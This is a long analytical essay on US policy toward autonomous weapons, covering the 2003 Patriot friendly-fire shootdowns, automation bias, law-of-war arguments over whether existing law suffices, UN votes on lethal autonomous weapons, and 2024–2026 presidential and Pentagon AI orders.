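The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British inquiry. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an earlier Army paper, puts it at less than ten seconds. The inquiry's figure is probably better, unless the two measure different things, because the inquiry had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, while Hawley mentions his figure only in passing. The inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado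 as its flight path changed if the crew had held their fire.

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could be fired until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18 fighters were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the findings of Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war. One Patriot battery mistook an F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told the air-defence command centre, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. Each report made the others more confident.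 The command centre then ordered two missiles fired, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

Hawley gives a different account, in which electromagnetic interference had produced a false track on the radar and there was no missile. The officer directing the battle ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He wanted to prepare to fire, but either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor flew to where the ballistic missile should have been, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

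These accounts may differ less than they seem to. Hawley himself calls the order "tantamount to an order to engage", and an official writing a short summary could easily have recorded it as a launch order. Central Command's summary also left out why the operators were fooled. But the standard concerns human judgment, so it matters whether the officer decided to fire or only to get ready.

### What the inquiries blamed

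Central Command found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules of engagement, and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, and it listed those rules among the causes, along with the software's criteria, the crew's training, the missing codes, the poor communications, the Tornado's faulty IFF and the route the aircraft had to fly.

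Central Command said nobody was disciplined over the F/A-18 either. An Army board did recommend reprimanding the officer who gave the order, because it believed he could have stopped the missile after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging him in hindsight.

The Defense Science Board reviewed the whole campaign and judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, hitting eight and probably the ninth. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same skies, roughly 4,000 for every enemy missile. The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That would be sensible under heavy missile attack, but it made little sense with so many friendly aircraft overhead. The board also found that the encrypted IFF system had performed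 very poorly. Exercises had shown this before the war, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

Patriot's error rate depends on what one counts. With about 60 batteries and 41,000 flights, the system had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, and two of those mistakes led to a launch, a rate that would please almost any engineer. But US batteries engaged only 11 targets in the war, so 18 per cent of those targets were friendly aircraft. The second figure is much more useful to a crew deciding whether to believe the symbol on the screen, and it was hardly a reason to trust the system without question.

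The Army had taught the crews to do that. In his 2007 paper, Hawley describes a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked, but the crews' training never covered this. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow everything else in the sky had deteriorated. The Army's board of inquiry thought Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little training.

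Ding (2024) traces the blame further back to how the Pentagon buys software. Contractors wrote it to a fixed specification, and soldiers tried it only near the end of development, when changing the design was slow and expensive. Hawley told Ding that one early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money.

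### Was the standard met?

The directive did not exist in 2003, and applying it to these cases now gives different results depending on how one interprets "appropriate levels of human judgment."

| Possible test | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| People decided where, why and under which rules to use the battery | Yes | Yes |
| A person decided to fire | Yes | Yes on Central Command's account, no on Hawley's |
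| The weapon did what its operators intended | It hit the object they meant to hit, which was not what they thought it was | No on Hawley's account |
| The operators had what they needed to judge well | No: they had a wrong symbol, missing codes and hardly any contact with headquarters | No: the reports repeated one another's error, and on Hawley's account the officer lost track of the mode |

The Congressional Research Service's reading is closest to the top row, and under it both shootdowns probably meet the requirement. Commanders had sent the batteries to Iraq and Kuwait for a lawful purpose and given their crews rules of engagement, and people were at the controls throughout. The Tornado shootdown meets even the stricter rule that many people wrongly believe the United States has, because the Patriot crew fired the missile themselves.

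The shootdowns should worry supporters of a human in the loop as much as supporters of the directive. A rule that a person must approve every attack would not have saved the Tornado. The Patriot crew had authority over the weapon, but nearly everything they knew about the target came from the weapon's own radar and software. In the F/A-18 case, three groups of people reviewed the evidence, which did more harm than good because they mistook one another's agreement for independent confirmation.

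One can fairly argue that Patriot would still have failed the standard. The directive requires a design that *allows* people to exercise judgment, and Hawley complains that the automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence what it did. Patriot also fares worse under the explanation that the United States gave in 2018. If machines are supposed to carry out their operators' intentions, a launcher that fires when an officer only wants it ready has failed badly.

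The directive's more detailed requirements on testing, training and controls are even harder to meet, and the Patriot system would have had difficulty meeting most of them in 2003. The directive therefore contains rules that address what went wrong, but "appropriate levels of human judgment" is the least useful of them.

### Why people go along with the machine

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for relying on an automated system more than its record justifies. People may stop checking the system or follow its advice against other evidence. Hawley's team thought the Patriot crews had done both.

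In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published one of the largest experiments on how people rely on AI advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, some of them with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, not operators in combat, but the result is still worrying for an army that gives its operators a short course and tells them the system works.

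Also in 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested more directly how people respond to advice about killing. In two experiments, participants judged whether people in briefly shown images were enemies or civilians and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. Participants still reversed their decisions in most cases where it disagreed, and ended up less accurate.

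Neither experiment used trained crews, and a good crew might do better, but the evidence from Patriot isn't encouraging. In 2006 the Army tested new software and a new command arrangement meant to prevent another shootdown, and Hawley observed the crews. Their training had gone badly, and there were far too many mistaken engagements and situations that could lead to them. The formal request to release the software mostly left out these problems. A decade later Hawley wrote that the Army had improved the training and now taught crews to question the system, but that the same kinds of error still occurred when a test departed from its script.

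People can also err by ignoring a machine that is right. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. Ding partly blames the display, which showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. In the 1970s an engineer who had served in Vietnam had argued unsuccessfully for adding an indicator that would show this. Bode and Watts (2021) discuss this case, two later airliner shootdowns and the Patriot incidents in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of what air defence operators actually contribute to targeting decisions.

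### Should the standard stay flexible?

The best argument for a flexible standard comes from what happened after the F/A-18 shootdown. The Air Force took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required crews to get approval from an Air Force controller for every shot. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. It did no harm only because Iraq had no more missiles for Patriot to intercept. If Iraq had launched a barrage, the stricter control might have led to far more deaths than the two mistaken shootdowns. Hawley is very pessimistic about automation, but he still thinks that defending against a large missile attack requires it.

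The right amount of human involvement also depends on the surroundings. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former Ranger platoon leader, describes authorising fire on the wrong position in Afghanistan in 2009 and having two of his own men wounded. He wants people to keep making the lethal decisions in close ground combat, but accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is less to confuse them. That seems sensible, but altitude is a poor place to draw the line, because friendly aircraft complicate identification in the sky too. The Tornado was flying at nearly 18,000 feet when a Patriot shot it down. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly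 F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025).

Critics can accept all of this and still object that the standard is undefined. Human Rights Watch is willing to treat missile defence differently from a drone that targets people, and a rule can make that distinction without leaving the Pentagon to decide what "appropriate" means.

Patriot also provides the best evidence that vague standards get weaker with use. For about 20 years, Hawley writes, American air defences were required to operate under "positive human control", another phrase that nobody clearly defined. In his experience, the requirement had little effect on how the Army built or used these systems. Officials would declare it met if there was a "warm body" at the controls. They could easily interpret "appropriate levels of human judgment" just as loosely, and nothing in its wording prevents that.

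Defenders reasonably reply that the directive's other requirements apply as well as the phrase. Under those requirements, a weapon that nobody had tested, or whose operators could not tell what mode it was in, should not be approved. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants weapons certified before the Pentagon signs a contract, argues that the conditions for overseeing a weapon are "largely fixed" once it is in service. If that is right, rules about design and testing will do more good than a stricter rule about who fires the weapon.

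But the Army had much of this information about Patriot before the war. It had found the misclassifications in tests and the IFF failures in exercises, and Hawley had written his paper. The Army still sent the system to Iraq in automatic mode, with crews who had learned to trust it. The directive now requires officials to examine such evidence, but a supervised defensive weapon like Patriot can be exempt from senior review.

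A definition could let the level of human involvement vary by weapon and still require that operators know what mode the weapon is in, have information besides the weapon's own classification, and have enough time to use it. Where those conditions cannot be met, it could restrict the weapon to settings where a wrong classification is unlikely to kill anyone but the enemy. The Patriot batteries of 2003 would have failed most of these requirements. The Senate's attempt to define the standard would cover such a case only if it addressed what operators are able to know, as well as whether they are present.

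The time available for judgment is the hardest part to write into a rule. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had perhaps a minute to decide, and Saxon predicted that this time would keep shrinking. If it does, commanders will have to exercise judgment earlier, when they decide whether to switch the weapon on and in which mode. The directive already permits this, but in 2003 the Army had thought least about that decision.

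## The law of war and the argument that existing law is enough

People who think the United States already has adequate rules usually base their case on the law of war, and rarely on the Pentagon's directive alone, because the Pentagon can rewrite the directive. The law of war covers every weapon, including those not yet invented, so they argue that autonomous weapons need no treaty or statute of their own.

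The main official version of the argument is in the Department of Defense's Law of War Manual, first issued in 2015. According to the Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023), the manual gives the department's staff authoritative legal guidance. It sets out the Pentagon's interpretation of the law, which sometimes differs from that of other countries. American diplomats have made much the same case at the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *Other Official Documents Related to the Law of War* lists nine American papers for those talks, from 2017 to 2023.

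### The argument in five premises

1. **The law governs people, not machines.** According to the manual, the rules on attacks "impose obligations on persons". A weapon doesn't have to know what a civilian is, but the person using it has to be able to use it lawfully.
2. **Distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to any weapon.** An officer who could not lawfully shell a village cannot lawfully send an autonomous drone to do the same damage.
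3. **Every weapon gets a legal review.** Pentagon lawyers examine it before troops receive it, and they should reject a weapon that nobody could use lawfully.
4. **Commanders answer for its use.** Nobody can court-martial a piece of software, but the officer who launched the weapon is still there.
5. **A new ban could forbid weapons that spare civilians.** Good sensors and software may hit the right target more often than a tired or frightened soldier would.

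These premises create a dilemma for anyone who wants a ban. A ban would add nothing against weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, because they are already illegal, and it would take away lawful, perhaps humane, weapons that can comply. Human Rights Watch had called for a ban, arguing that fully autonomous weapons could not meet legal standards. Schmitt (2013) replied in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* that if this were true, customary law would already prohibit them.

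Cherry (2021) also concludes that existing law is sufficient, but only if states add responsible policy and practice to it. This condition is significant because a government can change its policy on its own.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Suppose a truck-mounted enemy rocket launcher is parked in the market square of a small town. It has been firing at troops a few miles away, and an officer wants to destroy it with a missile.

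**Distinction** means that she may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, so she may target the launcher but not the shoppers or their cars. If she cannot tell whether the truck carries rockets or vegetables, the Pentagon's manual requires her to presume that it is civilian unless her information indicates otherwise. This rule was added in July 2023. Earlier editions stated that customary law contained no such presumption.

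**Proportionality** applies even when the target is lawful. An attacker may not strike if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage anticipated. Suppose a missile fired at a rocket launcher would probably kill 20 shoppers. If the launcher is out of rockets, the attack is surely unlawful. If it is about to fire on a crowded barracks, the answer is much harder, and the law has no formula for weighing the shoppers' lives against the soldiers'. The test is what the attacker could reasonably foresee when deciding to strike, so an unexpected death doesn't by itself make the attack illegal.

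**Precautions** are the feasible steps that reduce the harm. She could check the truck with a second sensor, use a smaller warhead or wait until three in the morning, when the square is empty. She must also call off the attack if a bus pulls up beside the launcher and the expected harm becomes excessive.

The best-known wording of the duty to check targets, "do everything feasible", comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States signed but never ratified. The United States does accept a duty to take feasible precautions. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* points out that the meaning of "feasible" has changed along with methods of gathering information. This considerably strengthens the argument that existing law is enough, because a commander who acquires a better camera may have to use it even if no new rule is negotiated.

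In another case, the officer replaces the missile with a loitering munition that circles over the town for six hours and attacks any launcher of that model. The officer sends it at three in the morning. The launcher spends the night in a garage and comes out at nine, when the market is full. The munition attacks it. The software made no error of distinction, because it identified the launcher correctly, but the officer judged proportionality six hours earlier, before the market filled.

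### Judging a strike before anyone knows where it will happen

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that states have long treated as a guardian of the law of war, accepts that this law governs people but draws the opposite conclusion. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that if only people can apply the rules, and people can't intervene once an autonomous weapon is active, they have to apply the rules beforehand to every strike the weapon might make. An officer would therefore have to consider the whole area and period in which the weapon will be active, and all the changes she could reasonably foresee.

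The Pentagon concludes from the premise that a machine need not understand the law, while the ICRC concludes that a person must be able to foresee roughly what the machine will do. Both conclusions can be true, and most of the practical disagreement is about how often a commander can foresee this.

Whether an object remains a military target while the weapon searches depends greatly on the kind of object. Radars, tanks and warships are military "by nature" and are likely to remain so however long the search lasts. Other objects become targets because of how the enemy uses them. The ICRC's examples are a hotel that temporarily houses troops and utility trucks that soldiers have taken over. A weapon that attacks trucks of that shape could easily hit civilians fleeing in similar ones. The ICRC wants a treaty to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. A launcher in a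 market would still qualify, so the ICRC also wants the treaty to limit where and for how long these weapons operate, and to keep them away from civilians.

People are the hardest targets to judge because their legal status can change in seconds. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target, but a man laying down his rifle may look much the same to a sensor as a man about to raise it. Even a white flag is ambiguous. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) cites a study that lists the United States among countries that treat it as a request to negotiate, and Belgium and France among those that treat it as surrender. A civilian stealing weapons from a base may be an ordinary thief or may be helping the enemy, and soldiers could lawfully fire at him for taking part in the fighting only if he is helping the enemy. The ICRC doubts that anyone could write a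 target profile that accounts for all these distinctions, and wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) separates two objections to autonomous weapons that are often confused. The critics' core objection is that computers cannot reliably tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. They also object that some weapons are too unpredictable to use with proper precautions. Better engineering could answer the first objection but might not answer the second, since a weapon can have an excellent average record and still fail in ways nobody expected.

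Defenders of existing law can reasonably reply that commanders have never had perfect foresight. A cruise missile may fly for an hour after launch, and someone may enter the target area in that time. The manual also suggests that precautions may matter more for weapons with sophisticated autonomous functions, and could include monitoring the weapon or making it switch itself off after a set time. In the example, the officer could limit the munition to half an hour before dawn, or to the fields outside the town. The ICRC would probably approve of such limits, but would want a treaty to require them instead of leaving them to the officer.

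The ICRC's objection to commanders relying on probabilities is weaker. It doubts that a commander could lawfully direct a complex swarm if she can predict its behaviour only as a probability distribution, but gunners have relied on tables of how far shells scatter for well over a century. A stronger version of the objection is that shells scatter around an aiming point in a pattern the army has measured, whereas a program that recognises vehicles may be right thousands of times and then wrong about every truck with a certain kind of tarpaulin. Those errors would all affect the same group of people.

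Hughes (2020), in *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control*, raises a more basic difficulty. He describes an autonomous weapon as acting both as a weapon and as a fighter, while the existing rules assume that humans will apply them. The Pentagon would reply that the machine is only ever a weapon. This describes the law correctly, but it does little to protect civilians in a market if the person who has to apply the law made her last decision six hours earlier.

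### What a legal review can establish

The Pentagon has required legal reviews of new weapons since 1974, three years before Additional Protocol I made them a duty for the countries that join it. According to the manual, reviewers ask whether:

- the weapon is of a kind that a treaty or customary law specifically prohibits, such as a chemical weapon;
- its intended use is "calculated to cause superfluous injury";
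- it is inherently indiscriminate.

If the weapon passes, reviewers should also consider whether the law restricts how troops may use that type of weapon. They may recommend training or rules of engagement to keep its use within those limits. If an autonomous weapon needs senior review, lawyers examine it in both rounds. The Pentagon's General Counsel, a civilian appointed by the President, coordinates on these reviews, according to the directive excerpts in the ICRC's *United States, Use of Autonomous Weapons*.

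The dispute about reviews is almost entirely about what "indiscriminate" means. The manual considers a weapon inherently indiscriminate if troops are incapable of using it in accordance with distinction and proportionality. The ICRC's test is much stricter, since it requires that troops be able to use the weapon lawfully in all normal or expected circumstances of its use.

Suppose a munition recognises launchers perfectly in open desert but confuses them with fuel tankers in towns. It passes the American test because it has a lawful use in the desert, but it fails the ICRC's test if the army expects to fight in towns as well. American lawyers would treat the risk in towns as a matter for the commander, because the law separates weapons that are illegal in themselves from illegal uses of lawful weapons. Schmitt accuses Human Rights Watch of blurring this distinction, and as a matter of law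 he has a point. But the distinction also means that passing a legal review shows only that someone could use the weapon lawfully somewhere.

Lawyers also worry about weapons whose behaviour they cannot foresee. Netta Goussac, then a legal adviser at the ICRC, argued in 2019 that a reviewer cannot give an opinion on a weapon without understanding its capabilities and foreseeing its effects. Test results are a fairly safe basis for judging a conventional bomb, but a much riskier one for deep learning software, because the results may not carry over to places where it wasn't tested.

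Even good test results are limited evidence of a weapon's reliability. If a weapon makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its error rate is below about 1 in 100. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 flawless trials. These results apply only to conditions like those of the trials, and an enemy will try to create different ones.

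The ICRC concludes that using a weapon whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain is "tantamount to blind firing". It thinks weapons that keep learning after activation would likely be indiscriminate by nature, and therefore already illegal.

Defenders of existing law can accept this point, because a reviewer who cannot foresee what a weapon will do should refuse to approve it, and that requires no new treaty. The logic is sound, and the ICRC comes close to conceding it by deriving its proposed ban from existing rules. The ICRC still wants a treaty because, it argues, developers and soldiers need clear limits. Whether a weapon is "sufficiently predictable" is a matter of degree, and at present a lawyer inside the department that wants the weapon decides what is sufficient. The department rarely publishes the lawyer's opinion, and an outsider would find it very difficult to challenge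 in court.

### Who answers for a mistake

The Department of Defense holds people, rather than machines, accountable for the use of autonomous weapons. When it released the 2023 directive, it repeated that those who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

Human Rights Watch says the directive leaves several concerns unresolved, including accountability. *Mind the Gap*, its 2015 report with the Harvard clinic, explains why accountability is a problem. If the munition in the example mistook a school bus for a launcher, it would be hard to convict anyone of a war crime, which generally requires intent or something close to it. Nobody intended to attack a bus, and the programmers did not know it existed. A commander can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crimes, but a munition cannot commit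 a crime, so there may have been none for her to prevent or punish. The victims' families would struggle to sue, because American law largely shields the government from claims over combat and gives considerable protection to contractors who build what it ordered.

Part of the question of who is responsible is easy to answer. An officer who sends an unreliable weapon over a busy town, knowing the danger, is responsible for her own recklessness, so there is no need to treat the weapon as her subordinate. The United States also remains responsible under international law for violations by its forces, whether a person or a machine made the error.

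The other reply is that people also escape punishment for honest mistakes with ordinary weapons. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a building that the Taliban had seized. The military disciplined 16 people administratively but prosecuted nobody, because it concluded that they had not known they were firing at a hospital. It disciplined nobody after a Patriot battery shot down an F/A-18 in 2003.

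This reply rebuts the idea that autonomy creates the gap, but it also weakens the premise it is meant to defend, that "commanders answer for its use". If commanders seldom face serious consequences for honest mistakes, their accountability is a weak safeguard for any weapon, and a weaker one for a weapon whose mistakes will nearly all be honest. Autonomous weapons could keep better records than a gunship crew, which would help investigators establish what happened, but a log showing that the software had 93 per cent confidence in its assessment of the bus would not settle whether anyone was at fault.

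The ICRC puts accountability outside the scope of its 2026 paper, so its case for a treaty doesn't depend on this objection.

### Weapons that might spare civilians

American diplomats made their most optimistic case for autonomy in weapons in *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a 2018 paper for the UN talks. The paper said autonomy could let munitions destroy or disable themselves when they miss, and could help commanders see where civilians are and estimate an attack's effects more accurately. It also said that automatic targeting could make strikes more precise, and that troops who can send a robot forward may have less need to shoot immediately in self-defence. It urged governments to encourage this work and not stigmatise it.

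Scharre's think tank, CNAS (2021), traces American weapons with autonomous functions to "Fido", a Second World War torpedo that steered towards the sound of a submarine. CNAS describes the addition of AI to such weapons as an effort to make them more discriminate.

Lawyers disagree about whether that effort can succeed. *Beyond the Ban*, by Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller, divides them into "techno-pessimists", who think these weapons will never be able to comply with the law, and "techno-optimists", who think they eventually will and could make war less violent. The paper compares the machines with human soldiers. This is the right comparison, since soldiers panic, take revenge and misread screens, and a machine only has to be better than they are. Critics can fairly ask for evidence, but very little public evidence from combat supports either side.

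Most of the benefits in the 2018 paper do not require a machine to choose its own targets. A program that shows an officer where civilians are sheltering leaves the decision to the officer, and a self-destruct timer does not select targets. No prominent proposal would prohibit either. The ICRC would ban only autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. It would restrict the rest, so a ship's gun that fires at missiles would still be allowed.

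The ban on targeting people has a real drawback. Suppose a robot guarding a building fired only at someone who was already shooting. Because it has no life to lose, it could wait longer than a frightened sentry and perhaps kill fewer bystanders. The ICRC's rule would forbid it however well it worked. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher warned in *Out of the loop* that the law of armed conflict balances military necessity against humanity and that misreading its rules upsets the balance. Overly strict rules can also upset it, just as loose ones can.

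The ICRC responds that a ban works best while few armies depend on the weapon, and it cites past bans as evidence. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had used them widely, but they banned anti-personnel mines only after mines had maimed large numbers of civilians. The United States has joined the ban on blinding lasers but not the mine treaty, which suggests that it is much more willing to give up weapons it has little use for.

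### The people who apply the law

All five premises depend on competent people who are free to give unwelcome advice. The wording of the law does not settle whether 20 shoppers are too many or whether a test programme was too limited, so someone has to make those judgements.

On 21 February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was replacing the Judge Advocates General of the Army, Navy and Air Force, the top uniformed lawyers of those services. In the Army and the Air Force, the Judge Advocate General is responsible for legal reviews of weapons. Two days later, Hegseth said on *Fox News Sunday* that he wanted lawyers who gave sound constitutional advice and did not act as "roadblocks".

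The following month, news organisations reported that the Pentagon was moving to close its civilian-harm policy office and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Both had carried out a 2022 plan by Hegseth's predecessor, Lloyd Austin, which placed specialists with the military commands to help prevent and investigate civilian deaths. Congress had written the centre into statute in December 2022, so the Pentagon cannot lawfully abolish it without Congress, but it can reduce the centre's staff. Former staff have said that most of the specialists lost their posts or moved to other work.

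Hegseth's broader answer is that the military had restricted itself too much. In a speech to senior officers in September 2025, he promised an end to "overbearing rules of engagement". The fairest version of his position is that much of what he has cut was policy that went beyond the law's requirements. An army can obey the law of war without a centre of excellence, and did for decades. The new Judge Advocates General have the same legal duties as the old ones, and federal law still forbids Pentagon officials to interfere with their independent advice.

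None of this shows that Pentagon lawyers have approved an unlawful weapon or strike. But the protection covers only their advice and does not stop the Secretary from removing them. A lawyer who has seen him remove her superiors and complain about roadblocks knows she may lose her job over an unwelcome opinion, and if she softens it, nobody outside the Pentagon will learn that she did. The specialists also matter, because proportionality depends on an estimate of civilian harm. A commander with a poor estimate can sincerely follow the rule and still kill far more people than she expected.

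This is a serious problem for the argument that existing law is enough, though it does not prove that a new treaty would work better, since the same lawyers would interpret it. Probably the best argument for a clear prohibition is that it leaves them less room for interpretation than a standard such as "excessive" or "feasible". The same problem applies to the all-lawful-uses clause that the Pentagon later demanded of AI companies, because in practice the department's own lawyers would usually decide which uses are lawful.

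### The American position at the United Nations

The United States has moved from supporting the UN's resolutions on autonomous weapons to opposing them. The General Assembly's disarmament committee, known as the First Committee, approved the first such resolution in 2023. Egypt's delegate commented that an algorithm might determine what is legal but could never determine what is ethical, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The votes since then are as follows:

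| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For |
| General Assembly, late 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against |
| First Committee, 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). A year later the United States, Israel and Burundi joined them in voting no. The 2025 resolution encouraged further exchanges and called on governments to finish the elements of a possible instrument "with a view to future negotiations", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Because the text was fairly mild and banned nothing, the US change of vote probably had more to do with the change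 of administration in Washington than with the wording.

The 2026 resolution went further and called for negotiations on rules. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea opposed it, and China was among those that abstained, according to The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*.

General Assembly resolutions cannot create a treaty by themselves. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified, and any one of them can block a decision. Arab News's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported an agreed text in early September, but governments still had to decide what to do next. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* describes their disagreement. Brazil, speaking for 47 states, and Algeria, speaking for the African countries, wanted binding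 rules. In early October Washington proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument, while the ICRC and campaign groups wanted the work done in one year.

This proposal fits the argument that existing law is enough, because a non-binding text can explain how that law applies without adding to it. The United States had already put forward draft articles in 2023 on prohibitions and other measures "on the basis of international humanitarian law". If existing law is the basis for such measures, a treaty would at best restate it.

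The convention's review conference met in Geneva that November. Brazil and six other countries (Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, but the proposal failed. Early on 21 November the conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal status. The instrument could be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

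Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". The ICRC regretted that governments had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty at once. Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, though most complaints about obstruction were about Russia.

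Washington made concessions on the mandate, which settles on two years and leaves the result open, when it had wanted five years and a non-binding result. But it kept its veto, so in 2028 it can block a binding protocol by itself. Even if it let one through, the protocol would bind the United States only if it chose to join. Supporters of a ban could also write a treaty among themselves outside the convention, as governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. They would not need American consent, but their treaty would not bind the United States either.

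## Presidential and Pentagon orders on military AI, 2024 to 2026

Much of American policy on military AI changes when one person signs a document, and Congress did not vote on any of the changes below. President Biden prohibited some uses of AI in national security in October 2024, and President Trump cancelled the prohibitions in June 2026. Between those orders, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to buy AI models that it could use for any lawful purpose. In September 2026, he announced a new command for autonomous warfare.

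### Biden's prohibited uses

On 24 October 2024 Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), a broad order on AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Most of the rules on use were in a companion document, the Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security. The framework covered national security systems, which the government's earlier rules on AI in civilian agencies had left out.

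Most of the framework's prohibitions protected people from misuse of AI by the government. Agencies could not use AI to track someone solely for exercising a constitutional right, for example, or to make the final decision on a person's immigration status. Two of them concerned the use of force:

- **Nuclear weapons.** Agencies had to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out a President's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.
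- **Civilian casualties.** Nobody could use AI to estimate the casualties of a strike beforehand unless the system had passed rigorous tests for that use and trained staff, who understood how it could fail, were responsible for the estimate.

The framework's casualty rule covered programs that Directive 3000.09 leaves out because they aren't weapons, such as one that estimates how many shoppers a strike on a market square would kill.

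The framework also listed "high-impact" uses, which agencies could continue if they met certain conditions. One such use was identifying people in real time from biometric data alone so that soldiers or police could act against them. An agency had to assess the risks of such a system, test it realistically and train its operators, including to guard against automation bias. The agency's own chief AI officer could waive these conditions.

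On autonomous weapons themselves the framework added very little, because it left them to the directive.

Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but he left NSM-25 in place for another 16 months.

### The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026

Hegseth signed the "Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War" on 9 January 2026. The Department of War (2026) addressed it to its senior leaders, the combatant commands and the heads of the defence agencies. It was one of three coordinated memos on AI that day, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight.

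The strategy is best known for giving acquisition officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into the Pentagon's AI contracts. Hegseth wanted models free of company usage policies that limit lawful military applications. By the end of January, officials were already citing the strategy to argue that they could use commercial AI whatever a company's policy said, as long as they obeyed US law, according to eWeek's *Pentagon and Anthropic at Odds Over Military AI Applications* (2026). This led Anthropic to refuse such terms.

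The strategy set no new rule on autonomous weapons and did not amend the directive, so the same weapons still needed senior review. But it changed the conditions under which officials apply the directive. Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". A month is probably long enough to put a chatbot on office computers, but it is far too short for the realistic testing that the directive requires of a weapon. Anyone putting a new model in a weapon would therefore have to miss the deadline or cut the tests short.

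He also set up a board that could waive requirements slowing the adoption of AI, unless they came from a statute. Directive 3000.09 does not come from a statute, but its text lets only the Deputy Secretary waive the senior review. There is no public sign that the board has tried to waive it. If the directive and the board's authority conflicted, the Secretary would decide which prevailed.

The "any lawful use" language also makes changes to the directive matter more. Fielding an autonomous weapon without senior review would violate Pentagon policy but not necessarily any law. If a contract allows any lawful use of a model and sets no other limit, the Pentagon can expand how its staff use the model by changing its own policy, without asking the company again.

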